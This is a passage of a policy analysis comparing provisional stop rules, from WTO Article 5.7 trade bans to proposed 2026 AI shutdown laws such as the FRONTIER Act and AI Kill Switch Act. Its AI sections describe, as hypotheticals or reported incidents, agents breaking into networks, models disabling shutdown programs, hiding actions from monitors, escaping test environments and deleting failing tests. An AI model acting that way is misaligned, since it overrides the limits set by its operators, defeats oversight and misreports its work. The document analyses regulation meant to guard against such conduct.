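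Nasdaq can delist a company if it decides the stock is too easy to manipulate, based on factors such as how many shares are available to the public and whether the company's auditors have a troubled record. It does not need stronger evidence of manipulation than the SEC had, so a company can lose its listing even if no one has proved the suspicion that first stopped trading in its shares.

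## Provisional trade bans when the science is incomplete

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules let a government block a food or plant import before scientists can assess the risk, but the government must then look for the missing evidence and review the ban within a "reasonable period of time". That deadline is much looser than the SEC's ten days. The European Union's provisional ban on five cattle hormones dates from 2003 and appears to still be in force.

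### Two conditions to start, two to continue

The WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* covers measures that protect people, animals and plants from pests, diseases and unsafe food. A country must normally base such a measure on a risk assessment and may not maintain it without sufficient scientific evidence. Article 5.7 makes an exception when the evidence is insufficient.

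In *Japan – Agricultural Products II* (1999), the WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, divided the exception into four conditions. A country may adopt a provisional measure only if:

1. the relevant scientific evidence is insufficient, and
2. the measure rests on the pertinent information available, which can include other countries' restrictions.

It may keep the measure only if it also:

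3. seeks the additional information needed for a more objective risk assessment, and
4. reviews the measure within a reasonable period.

A country that fails any one of these loses the exception.

The case concerned Japan's quarantine rules for fruit such as apples and cherries. Japan made exporters show that a pest treatment worked on each variety separately, in case some varieties responded differently. Japan failed the third condition because none of the information it had gathered addressed whether variety affects how well the treatment works. Its duty to review the rule began on 1 January 1995, and it failed the fourth condition because about four years without a proper review was too long when the answer would have been fairly easy to get.

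The Appellate Body never had to decide whether Japan's evidence had initially been insufficient. A ban that was lawful when imposed can therefore become unlawful only because the government didn't investigate.

Article 5.7 gives people who want to keep a stop in place a reason to look for the missing evidence, because they lose the stop if they don't. The "cannot rule it out" standard gives them no such reason, and a clinical hold leaves that search to the drug's sponsor.

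In *US – Continued Suspension* (2008), the WTO's Appellate Body explained that this duty requires a government to make its best efforts from the day it adopts the measure, but not to guarantee or predict the results. The government should be able to say what is missing from the evidence and what it will do to fill the gaps.

Article 5.7 has two tiers, although they differ from a court's. The first standard is low, but a country may not impose even a provisional measure unless some pertinent information points to a possible risk. The higher standard applies once there is enough evidence for a risk assessment, and the country must then base the measure on such an assessment or drop it. There is no fixed date for this change, and until it happens the government mainly has to show that it is investigating.

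### Doubt and missing evidence

Japan lost another case in 2003, over fire blight, a bacterial disease of apple trees and related plants. Its rules barred apples from any American orchard if inspectors found the disease within 500 metres of it, and required at least three inspections of each orchard a year.

Scientists and growers had about 200 years of experience with fire blight. The panel that first heard the case found that ripe, healthy-looking apples were unlikely to carry an infection. Even an infected apple could have infected a plant in Japan only through a series of steps that no experiment had demonstrated. Japan replied that fire blight had crossed oceans and that nobody had traced how. It called this "unresolved uncertainty" and argued that Article 5.7 should cover it.

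In *Japan – Apples*, the WTO's Appellate Body held that Article 5.7 applies when evidence is insufficient, not whenever there is scientific uncertainty. Evidence is insufficient if it does not allow an adequate risk assessment. In this case, experts could estimate the chance that American apples would bring fire blight into Japan, even though they could not explain every past outbreak.

The evidence is still insufficient if scientists have studied a question for decades without getting reliable results.

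The distinction between uncertainty and insufficient evidence matters for any rule that someone can trigger by saying "we do not know". That can mean that nobody can estimate the risk, or that the estimate falls somewhere between zero and certainty. In the earlier worked example, after a test found no hazard, there was still about a 1 percent chance that the AI model was dangerous. The company would not know that the model was safe, but it could resume work because 1 percent is below its 25 percent threshold. A rule based on uncertainty could still keep the run stopped, while a rule based on insufficient evidence would do so only if the company had no idea how often its test missed a real hazard. The company then could not estimate the risk from the test result, and could reasonably keep the run stopped while it measured the test's error rates.

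A rule based on uncertainty could also last indefinitely. The Appellate Body observed in 2008 that scientists can always do more research, and that this possibility alone does not make the existing evidence insufficient.

The distinction is easier to apply to plant diseases than to AI because the WTO agreement defines a risk assessment for plant diseases. The assessment must evaluate how likely a disease is to enter, establish itself or spread, and what the consequences would be. An AI rule based on Article 5.7 would need an equivalent definition. Without one, people who wanted a stop could call every assessment inadequate, and people who wanted to resume could accept a very limited one.

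### The hormone ban

Some countries, including the United States and Canada, let farmers use hormones to make cattle grow faster. The EU banned six of these hormones for that purpose, along with meat from treated animals. The United States and Canada challenged the ban and won at the WTO in 1998. The EU's studies had shown a general cancer risk from hormones but had not examined the residues left in meat.

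The EU then funded new research and asked the United States and Canada for their data. In April 1999, its scientific committee concluded that one hormone, oestradiol, could cause cancer. For the other five, it said too little was known to estimate the risk numerically. It could not set a safe level for any of the six and was most worried about children who had not reached puberty.

The European Union's *Directive 2003/74/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2003) kept a permanent ban on the hormone oestradiol and made the ban on five other hormones provisional. David Byrne, the EU's health commissioner, said the ban rested on a thorough risk assessment, according to CORDIS's *EU bans growth promoting hormones*. The Office of the US Trade Representative argued in its *U.S. Oral Statement* (2008) that the EU had merely repackaged its old ban. That was true for American ranchers,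 since the same six hormones were still off limits. But the EU now had to keep looking for evidence on the five hormones under the provisional ban.

The United States and Canada kept their trade sanctions in place, and the EU brought its own case against them. The panel had to consider whether the evidence on the five hormones was insufficient. An expert committee of two United Nations agencies had already assessed all five, and international standards existed for four. The panel reasoned that the evidence had therefore once been sufficient, and that only a "critical mass" of new evidence that called into question the fundamentals of existing knowledge could make it insufficient.

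The WTO's Appellate Body overturned this test in 2008 and described scientific change as a spectrum. Small advances do not make an earlier body of evidence insufficient, but a scientific revolution isn't necessary either. New evidence is enough if it comes from a qualified and respected source and casts doubt on whether scientists can still assess the risk objectively.

Their example concerned children's hormone levels. A 1994 study, using a test 100 times as sensitive as the usual one, found much less oestradiol in children before puberty than earlier studies had. If children make less of a hormone than scientists thought, the residue in a piece of beef adds proportionally more. To illustrate with invented numbers, one unit of residue adds 1 percent to a child's daily production if the child makes 100 units, but 10 percent if the child makes 10.

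The study was far from conclusive. One of the panel's experts said nobody had adequately validated the new test, although he accepted that boys' levels were probably lower than scientists had believed. The study also measured only oestradiol, which the EU had banned permanently, not the five hormones in dispute. The Appellate Body nevertheless thought the panel should have explored whether the finding mattered for those five.

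So a single credible study can reopen a question that decades of research seemed to have settled. That seems about right for a hazard to children's health. However, a government reluctant to lift a ban could also keep funding studies until one raised a doubt, a freedom the SEC did not have in *Sloan*.

Disagreement among scientists does not by itself make evidence insufficient, because a country may base a full risk assessment on a respected minority view. But if the minority believes that nobody can yet assess the risk objectively, the country may adopt a provisional ban. A government supported by a few credible dissenters may therefore be able to defend a ban in either way, but only a provisional ban obliges it to keep investigating.

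A country's tolerance for risk can also affect how much evidence it needs. The panel had wanted to keep the two entirely separate, but the Appellate Body thought that a country seeking more protection than the international standard offers might have to study things that were not studied for the standard, as long as its preference did not decide the answer in advance. Similarly, an AI company that will accept a 25 percent chance of danger can use a cruder test than one that will accept only 1 percent.

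The judges did not decide whether the provisional ban was lawful. They found too many flaws in the panel's work, including its use of two experts whose institutional ties had compromised the panel's impartiality, and the facts were too contested for the judges to finish the analysis themselves. According to ASIL's *Hormone Ban in Dispute Again*, the WTO rejected neither the ban nor the sanctions. The judges recommended another round of proceedings.

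### Europe's own rule

The 2003 directive cites Article 7 of the EU's *General Food Law*, Regulation 178/2002, which states the precautionary principle for food. Under it, officials may take provisional measures if they have assessed the available information and identified a possible harm to health, "but scientific uncertainty persists". Japan wanted to read similar wording into Article 5.7 a year later.

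| | WTO agreement, Article 5.7 | EU food law, Article 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Too little evidence for a risk assessment, but some sign of a possible risk | A possible harm to health, with scientific uncertainty remaining |
| Duty to investigate | Stated outright | Not stated, though the measure applies "pending further scientific information" |
| Severity of the measure | No more restrictive of trade than required, under a separate provision | Proportionate, and no more restrictive of trade than required |
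| Review | Within a reasonable period, depending on how hard the information is to get and on the type of measure | Within a reasonable period, depending on the risk and the type of information needed |

A provisional ban could therefore satisfy Article 7 and still break WTO rules, if experts could assess the risk but some doubt remained. The gap may be narrower in practice, because Article 7 measures apply while officials wait for a "more comprehensive" assessment, which suggests that the one they have is incomplete. After the 2008 ruling, the EU also told other members that panels should not ignore genuine scientific uncertainty, particularly when new evidence challenges earlier assessments (WTO, 2008). The Appellate Body had rejected a nearly identical description of Article 5.7 in the apples case.

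### How long is reasonable?

The hormone directive took effect on 14 October 2003. *Hormones in Meat*, from Ireland's food safety regulator (FSAI), describes the prohibition as current law, and a summary by Parlementaire Monitor still lists the substances as "provisionally prohibited". If nothing has changed, the provisional ban had been in force for 23 years by October 2026.

The European Union did set dates elsewhere in the same directive. It gave the European Commission two years to report on alternatives to oestradiol for treating certain illnesses in cattle, and it ended another veterinary use on 14 October 2006. For the five provisional bans, it asked the Commission only to seek more information and keep them under "regular review".

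Neither the government nor the exporters can know in advance when a "reasonable period" will end. The ban also continues by default, so another country has to bring a case to challenge it, and cases are slow. The Appellate Body ruled five years after the directive and still did not decide whether it was legal. Japan's four years were too long for research that was easy to do, but that is little guide to how long a government may take over a hard question.

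There are good reasons to keep the period flexible. Testing a treatment on another variety of apple is quick, but the EU pointed out that cancers can take a long time to appear. A single limit based on the time needed for apple tests would end every ban on a slow-acting hazard before anyone could study the hazard. In an emergency, a government has to act on limited information, and the Appellate Body has said that it would take this into account when judging the government's later efforts. It has also recognized that responsible governments commonly act with caution when the harm could be irreversible. Exporters may hold much of the relevant data, and a fixed end date could tempt them to withhold it and wait for the ban to expire.

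These reasons support different deadlines for different hazards, but they don't show that a ban should have no date. A government that can name the missing evidence and the steps to get it, as expected under the 2008 ruling, can usually estimate when those steps will be finished. It could publish that date with the ban and explain any delay. The date might be ten years away for a cancer study, while for the AI company in the opening example it would be the day its two-week test ends.

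A drafter should be more careful about copying the penalty in Article 5.7. A government that neglects its research loses the right to keep the ban, which is fair to exporters but removes protection from people who had no part in the neglect. That may be acceptable for a quarantine rule on cherries. If the hazard could be catastrophic, handing the investigation to someone else would be safer than letting work resume because the first investigators did nothing.

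## The FRONTIER Act's 45-day and 90-day orders

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce stop work on an AI model for up to 45 days on a preliminary judgment, and then for 90 days at a time on a written finding. The feared harm must be equally grave and imminent for both orders, so only the Secretary's certainty has to increase. But the bill doesn't state how certain the Secretary must be at either stage, and Congress has not passed it.

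### Which dangers qualify

The emergency power, in Section 8, applies only to an "imminent catastrophic risk" from a frontier model.

A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. A fall in share prices does not count towards the $1 billion. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

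- giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

The bill defines an *imminent catastrophic risk* as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". People usually call a danger imminent when the harm is about to happen, but under this definition only the risk has to be present or impending. If a company is already running a model that could help someone build a weapon next year, the risk is arguably present today. The company would reply that this reading makes the word "imminent" almost meaningless. The bill doesn't settle which reading is right, so a court might have to.

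A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and a *frontier developer* is any company that has trained or started to train one.

### One case, from day 0 to day 135

Suppose a company's engineers use an AI agent to write code, and the agent breaks into an electric utility's network without anyone telling it to. An outside verifier who monitors the company concludes that the agent could soon cut power to a city's hospitals. The verifier must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours of reaching that conclusion. The Secretary orders the company to stop using the agent, and each later step happens about as late as the bill allows.

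| Day | Step | Who must show what |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Provisional order | The Secretary must make a preliminary determination that there is an imminent catastrophic risk |
| 10 | Company's last chance to request a hearing | Nobody has to show anything yet |
| 40 | Decision after the hearing | The Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the provisional order |
| 44 | Final order | The Secretary must find in writing that there is an imminent catastrophic risk, and give facts and reasons |
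| After 44 | Lawsuit | The company must persuade a judge that the final order is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful |
| 134 | Final order lapses | To renew it, the Secretary must make a new finding |

Normally the Secretary would have to warn the company before day 0 and give it a chance to fix the problem and be heard. In this case the Secretary decides there is no time, explains why in writing, and serves the explanation with the order. The company must then get a prompt chance to fix the problem. Congress must receive a copy within three days, but the Secretary doesn't have to publish a provisional order, so the public might not hear of it for weeks.

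The order must list the conditions for lifting it and any repair that would remove the danger. For example, the Secretary might require the company to fix its network controls and then run the agent 200 times on isolated machines without a break-in. If the company does this by day 20, the Secretary must lift the order that day. The Secretary must also lift it if the danger has passed for some other reason. The company can apply at any time to have the order lifted, and the Secretary has 14 days to answer. The bill doesn't assign the burden of proof for these applications, but the company will usually have to supply the evidence because it has the agent and the logs.

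The company requests a hearing on day 10. The Secretary, or an officer the Secretary chooses, must hold it and decide within 30 days. The company is entitled to see all the information the Secretary relied on. Once a company has requested a hearing, the Secretary can issue a final order only after deciding the matter and while the provisional order is still in force. The provisional order lapses on day 45, and work resumes by default if the Secretary has not issued a final order by then, so a careful Secretary signs it by day 44.

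A company can shorten the provisional stop by requesting a hearing early, because the order also lapses seven days after the hearing decision. If the company requests a hearing on day 1, the decision is due by day 31 and the order ends by day 38. Testers who started on day 0 and took the European code of practice's minimum of 20 business days would finish only about three days before the decision is due.

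The final order lasts 90 days. Unless the Secretary renews it, the engineers can use the agent again on day 135, even if nobody has repaired anything.

The civil penalty for violating an order is up to $10 million, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a company that ignored both orders for all 134 days could owe $1.34 billion. A person who willfully violates an order, or directs someone else to, could go to prison for up to 10 years. The government can also get an injunction to enforce an order without proving irreparable harm, which courts usually require.

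### How much more the Secretary must prove

The House bill does not define "preliminary determination" or say how much evidence a "finding" requires, so a final order may not need stronger evidence than a provisional one, though the Secretary must explain it more fully. The written statement must give the factual basis and the principal reasons. If the Secretary has already published testing methods that bear on the question, the statement must include a technical assessment that uses them. A Secretary who has published no such methods can skip the assessment, which creates an incentive not to publish any.

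The closest the bill comes to a standard of proof is "adequate evidence", another term it leaves undefined. Oddly, this standard applies at the hearing on the provisional order, so the Secretary has an explicit burden of proof only for the order that is supposed to need less evidence. The Secretary would probably also use the hearing record to support the final order, and might well gather stronger evidence for it, but the bill doesn't require stronger evidence. The officer who judges the Secretary's case may also be someone the Secretary picked, whereas mine operators can challenge an inspector's order before an independent commission.

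After the final order, the company can sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must handle the case as quickly as possible. The order stays in force during the case unless the court decides otherwise. The court can overturn the order only if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". Under this test, the court mainly asks whether the official considered the evidence and gave a sensible explanation, not whether the official was right.

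Courts can review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order follows it. If the Secretary stops a project for 45 days and then lets the order lapse, a court may never review the evidence.

The Act is also unclear about what the Secretary has to be certain of. Both orders concern a "foreseeable and material risk", which is much easier to establish than a probable harm. In the earlier worked example, a test that flagged a hazard raised its probability from 5 percent to about 30 percent. If a 5 percent chance of a catastrophe is already "material", the Secretary could make the final finding on day 0, and the second tier would add little. If "material" means something like 25 percent, whether the stop could continue would depend on the test result. Congress could make the tiers meaningfully different by requiring reasonable grounds for the provisional order and a preponderance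 of the evidence for the final one, but it would also have to specify how large a risk counts as material.

### Repeats and renewals

The Secretary can't issue provisional orders one after another on the same facts, the way the SEC did with its trading suspensions before *SEC v. Sloan*. A repeat order against the same company for the same or substantially similar work must rest on "materially different" facts and circumstances.

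Final orders have a looser renewal rule. The Secretary can renew them any number of times, for up to 90 days each, by making a new finding before the current order lapses. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, calls this a "fresh finding". The bill requires only that the finding reflect the facts at the time of renewal, not that it rest on new evidence. If nothing has changed, the old evidence may still describe those facts.

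That is reasonable if the company in the example still hasn't fixed its network controls, but harder to defend if the original evidence was weak and nobody has run a better test since. Unlike the WTO rule on provisional bans, the FRONTIER Act does not require the Secretary to keep looking for better evidence. The company also has no right to a new hearing when the Secretary renews a final order, although it can go back to court.

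The strict rule for provisional orders creates the opposite problem. Suppose the test of the coding agent finishes on day 50 and confirms that the agent can reach the hospitals' power supply. The provisional order lapsed on day 45, so the Secretary must issue another provisional order before a final one, and can do that only if the facts are materially different. The test result is arguably a new fact, but the company's lawyers would call it better evidence of the old facts, and the Court's reasoning in *Sloan* would give them some support. A Secretary who missed the renewal deadline on day 134 would face the same argument.

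The SEC could take its better evidence to a court, but under the FRONTIER Act the government might have no alternative, because Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue to block any official who tried another way. This protects developers from officials who might interpret an old emergency law too broadly to avoid the hearing and the deadlines, but it makes a missed deadline much more dangerous. Congress could fix this by specifying that new test results count as a material difference even if they concern the original incident.

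The exclusivity rule binds only federal officials, and it doesn't cover a restriction that an agency imposes on substantially different grounds. A separate part of the bill would block new state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting for AI developers, but it doesn't mention emergency shutdown powers, such as the one proposed in California (described in the next section).

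### What an order can reach

An order can cover a model's development, release or internal use, or only part of one of these, such as a single purpose or group of users. The Secretary could therefore stop the engineers from using the coding agent for ordinary work but still let them test it. Even a complete halt to release would not prevent outside evaluators from testing the model, because the bill's definition of deployment excludes access given mainly for evaluation.

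Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order also covers modified copies of the model and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs.

Stored models are harder to protect because the Secretary can't suspend storage, even though the definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from storing a model. If spies are about to steal the weights, ordering the company to stop using the model won't stop them. The Secretary could make better security a condition of resuming use, which would at least give the company a strong reason to improve it.

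### Dangers below the bar

A rule could allow a short stop for a smaller or more distant danger and require a graver danger for a long stop. The FRONTIER Act doesn't do this, so some serious dangers don't qualify even for the first 45 days. A model that might kill 20 people tomorrow doesn't meet the threshold. Neither does one that might cause $10 million of damage in each of 500 separate incidents, although the total would be $5 billion.

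A strict reading of "impending" could also make the Secretary wait too long. If a training run is likely to produce a dangerous model in six months, the best time to stop it may be now, before the company takes the risky step, but under that reading the Secretary could not act until the danger was much closer. It is unclear whether the bill covers early training runs at all, because it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and a run in its first weeks may not have used that many. However, the definition of a frontier developer includes companies that have only started such a run, which suggests that the drafters wanted to cover it.

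The Act's most important gap is that the Secretary of Commerce could not stop an AI project merely because too little is known to judge its risk, as the FDA can with a drug trial. To halt the training run in the opening example, the Secretary would have to determine, at least provisionally, that it posed a material risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. If the company had never tested what its model could do, the Secretary might have nothing on which to base that judgment. A company with poor tests could therefore be harder to stop than one with good tests, the reverse of what happens under OpenAI's "cannot rule it out" rule.

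For the largest developers, the bill offers a partial remedy. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official who would run most of the system, could order an extra outside assessment at any time. But work could continue during the assessment, when the danger is least understood.

Section 8 doesn't require the Secretary to weigh a danger against the cost of stopping, either, although a comparison of harms and benefits is what ended the Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause. Suppose an order costs a company $10 million a day and might prevent a $1 billion loss. A 45-day stop costs $450 million, so it is worthwhile only if the loss is more than 45 percent likely. Both orders together cost more than $1.3 billion, which exceeds the loss itself. But most people would accept a far higher cost to save lives, and many of the dangers in the definition could do much more than $1 billion in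 damage. The Secretary can also decline to issue an order, or can restrict only the riskiest use.

The outside verifiers have to judge whether a company's precautions are good enough for the expected benefits of its models to outweigh the catastrophic risks.

### Supporters and critics

Supporters praise the bill as a whole but say less about its emergency orders. Daniel King, of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, calls it the most promising proposal so far for governing risks from frontier AI. The bill doesn't write today's technical standards into law, and the Department of Commerce would intervene directly only when a catastrophic risk was imminent. King also quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who had considered an earlier and much longer draft "net-negative as written" but called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

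The FRONTIER Act's sponsors present its narrow reach as an advantage. Representative Scott Franklin said it focuses on only a handful of companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The narrow reach spares small companies paperwork. It also weakens the emergency power, because the Secretary can stop any frontier developer but will get reliable warnings about only a few.

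Only a "very large" developer must hire a licensed verifier, and only those verifiers must refer an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours. To count as very large, a company must have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years. That probably describes about five companies. King points out that a company could spend well over $10 billion on research before it earned anything, and would have no verifier. King would count a company as very large if it met either threshold.

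Smaller frontier developers must still report critical safety incidents, such as losing control of a model, to the Under Secretary within 72 hours. The Under Secretary must review these reports but doesn't have to pass them on to the Secretary. Employees can also file reports, but the Under Secretary may ignore those reports, and the bill doesn't protect employees whose company punishes them for reporting. The Secretary never has to issue an order, no matter how alarming a report or a verifier's referral is.

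The bill contains no appropriation, so the Under Secretary's office would also start without its own funding. The only fees the bill authorizes are meant to cover the cost of registering developers. The earlier draft would have authorized $100 million a year through fiscal year 2029 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body that had a role in that draft's system. King wants Congress to invest heavily in the center even if the FRONTIER Act still leaves it out, so that officials have reliable testing methods.

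The lack of appropriated money may be the most serious weakness for a two-tier stop. An official can sign a provisional order in an afternoon, but the Secretary then has at most 45 days to gather evidence, hold a hearing and write a finding. Without money for engineers or test equipment, the office would depend on the verifier or on the company it had just stopped. If neither produced a clear answer, the Secretary would have to let the order lapse or sign a final order on much the same evidence as the provisional one. Congress could appropriate the money in a separate law, so this weakness is easier to fix than the undefined standards.

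King also worries about the computing threshold. The Under Secretary could raise it but not lower it, so a company that learned to build equally capable models with less computing power could fall outside the system. The Secretary could then not use the emergency power on its models, however dangerous they were.

### Where the bill stands

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with two cosponsors from each party. The House referred it to two committees the same day. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), showed no further action as of early September.

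Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor, wanted a committee to debate and amend the bill in September. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that he also hoped to add rules on containing models, after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But efforts to pass binding AI safeguards stalled in Congress that month, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). November reports of a revised FRONTIER Act remain unconfirmed, and a revision could change any of the July provisions. If the bill doesn't become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

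## Other shutdown powers proposed or enacted for AI

Most of the other American shutdown powers proposed for AI in 2026 rely less on deadlines than the FRONTIER Act does. Governments could use them after an incident, when officials saw an urgent threat, or when a judge agreed. None of these proposals is law. European Union (EU) law already allows provisional bans on AI products, which become settled if no other government objects in time.

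### An incident instead of a forecast

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The Secretary would not have to predict anything. Representative Ted Lieu introduced the bill on 23 July, the same day as the FRONTIER Act, and the U.S. House of Representatives lists it as H.R. 9917. Lieu's draft of 13 July counts four kinds of incident:

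- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the AI system down
- behaviour that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- the system hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

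The best argument for this trigger is that a past event is easier to establish than a future risk. Officials who can't agree whether the chance of a catastrophe is 5 or 30 percent can usually agree whether a model ignored a shutdown command. American mine inspectors can likewise issue orders after an accident without first showing that the mine is still dangerous. Since three of the four kinds of incident require no injury, the Secretary would not have to wait for a disaster.

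But some of the four kinds are harder to recognize than others. A log can show that a model disabled its shutdown program, but not what the model intended. The definition of lost control is also very broad. A coding agent that deletes a failing test to make its program look finished has arguably pursued a goal nobody intended, which would make this a covered incident. The main limit on the Secretary's response would then be that it must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

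The draft doesn't state how sure the Secretary must be, either. In the opening example, where a model contacted an outside server, the Secretary could call the connection a loss of control on the first day or wait two weeks for the test. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes the bill's targets as systems deemed capable of "catastrophic harm", but under the 13 July draft, a dangerous capability is not enough without an incident.

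The power would reach only AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing, and only companies that earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous calendar year. On a strict reading, a company's newest model would be exempt because it had no sales that year. This gap would be easy to close, since the Secretary would have to update both definitions within 90 days and every year after that. The Secretary might also hear about an incident late, because companies would have 15 days to report one, compared with 72 hours under the FRONTIER Act.

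### Incidents during tests

The draft doesn't count an event as a covered incident if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail, and the draft requires it to happen in a controlled environment that simulates real conditions.

The exclusion protects honest testing. A safety team might, for example, tell a model that the company will replace it tomorrow, then watch whether the model disables the shutdown program. If a bad result could lead the government to shut down the company's main product, the company would have a strong reason to run gentler tests.

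But *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. If a model under test broke into a supplier's server, the Secretary could argue that it was no longer in a controlled environment. The company could reply that the break-in was part of "other structured testing", which the draft does not define. Lieu could settle this by excluding only events whose effects stay inside the test environment.

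Even that narrower exclusion would keep out good evidence. If a model disables its monitor in nine tests out of ten, it is probably dangerous, but the Secretary could not act until it did so in ordinary use. Congress could let test results support an order while forbidding fines based on them, but companies would still fear the order and might test less.

### An order with no end date

The Secretary could order a company to stop running a system, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or shut the system down. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, which would help investigators find out what happened. It would also have to notify users where practicable and confirm that it had obeyed the order. The government would then check that it had.

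Suppose the Secretary issues an order on 1 March. The company has 48 hours, until 3 March, to ask for reconsideration, and asking does not pause the order. The Secretary then has five days to answer. If 8 March passes without an answer, the request counts as denied. The company can also ask a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order, but must do so within 60 days, by 30 April.

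Because the Secretary's silence counts as a refusal, the company gets an answer quickly, but a busy or reluctant Secretary can keep the order in force by doing nothing. The draft would entitle the company to a hearing before the Secretary could fine it up to $20 million a day for disobeying the order, but not to a hearing on the order itself.

The order has no expiry date or release condition. If the company proved in June that a faulty tool had caused the incident, the Secretary could presumably lift the order, but the draft has no procedure for requesting this after the deadlines pass.

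This problem comes partly from the trigger. New evidence can change a forecast but not the fact that an incident happened, so asking the same question again cannot end the stop. A review has to address a different question, such as whether the incident is likely to recur. Otherwise, the Secretary could end up like the mine agency that held an air compressor for 37 days while the evidence against it got weaker. The trigger would work better if it started a stop of, say, 30 days, which the Secretary could extend only by finding a serious chance of a repeat.

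The draft is more careful about scope. When writing the rules for shutdown capability, the Secretary must consider requiring companies to be able to slow a system down, disable one of its capabilities or switch its users to an earlier version. The Secretary must also consider whether such a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. A hospital that relies on a model for scheduling might lose very little by going back to last year's version for a week. Less disruptive measures need less evidence to justify them, so these partial measures could sensibly begin earlier. The draft links them to "evidence of a credible risk" of an incident, which is a lower standard than an actual incident. However, it only requires the Secretary to consider such a framework, and the power to issue emergency orders still depends on an incident.

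### More process for the less urgent order

California's Government Operations Agency took a different approach in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a November 2026 report. Governor Gavin Newsom had commissioned it in September through *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which states that California needs to act because Congress has not. Four outside experts advised the agency, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Rob Reich of Stanford University.

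The report recommends letting the state issue two kinds of order. If the state had a "credible reason" to see an imminent threat, it could order an immediate shutdown that would stay in force until a court reviewed it. For less urgent problems, such as weak controls on who can use a model, the state could order the company to correct them, and the company could contest that order before it took effect.

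A company gets less chance to object before a shutdown than before a repair, even though a shutdown usually costs it far more, because more harm could happen while the two sides argue. Waiting ten days for a hearing could expose the public to an attack that an earlier shutdown would have prevented, while a weak access rule that a company has had for a year will probably do little damage in another ten days. American mine law also gives operators more process when a danger is less urgent, whereas the FDA refused to let even its less urgent clinical holds wait for appeals.

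California's tiers therefore depend on urgency, not on how long the stop has lasted. An official who wants to avoid an argument has a reason to call every danger imminent. Prompt court review would be the best protection against this, so the legislature should set a deadline for it. Without a deadline, the wait could be about 14 days, as with a restraining order, or more than three years, as in the M-Class mine case.

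The legislature would also have to decide what the court should check. If the court only checked whether officials had a credible reason on the first day, the stop could continue indefinitely on the evidence that started it. If the state had to prove by the hearing that the threat was real, the emergency order would become a two-tier stop with the hearing as its review deadline. "Credible reason" is not an established American standard of proof. It sounds close to reasonable suspicion, the standard on which the surveyed judges disagreed most.

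The report also recommends letting the state cap *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The state could set the cap before anyone found a fault in a particular model. The cap would work more like a hold point than an emergency stop, because the company would have to halt before a risky step even if the step showed no sign of danger. The Governor of California says these developments could bring more dangerous incidents and even a loss of human control over AI development without stricter checks.

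### Proof to a judge before the stop

In October 2026, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, confirmed that it was circulating a draft federal bill on suspending AI models. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), which draws on reporting by Politico, the Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend a model. It would need to show an imminent threat of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its creator's control.

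Independent evaluators on a Commerce Department register could examine AI companies, and the companies could pay them if the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent threat would have 72 hours to tell the department. No other federal department, agency or officer could suspend a model's development, release or internal use.

The best reason for going to court first is that the judge is independent of the agency that wants the stop. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could issue an order and then choose the officer who reviews it. A wrongful stop can also be very expensive, and a company may never recover the money. Anthropic says that export controls halted access to two of its models for 19 days, from 12 June to 1 July 2026. The News International does not link this episode to the draft, but the episode may help explain why the company wanted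 a single, limited route to a suspension.

Reporters have called the thresholds high, and The News International points out that Anthropic would be subject to the law it drafted. The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, an approach Democrats have resisted. Anthropic called the policies "sensible" and said the bill was in line with its Advanced AI Framework.

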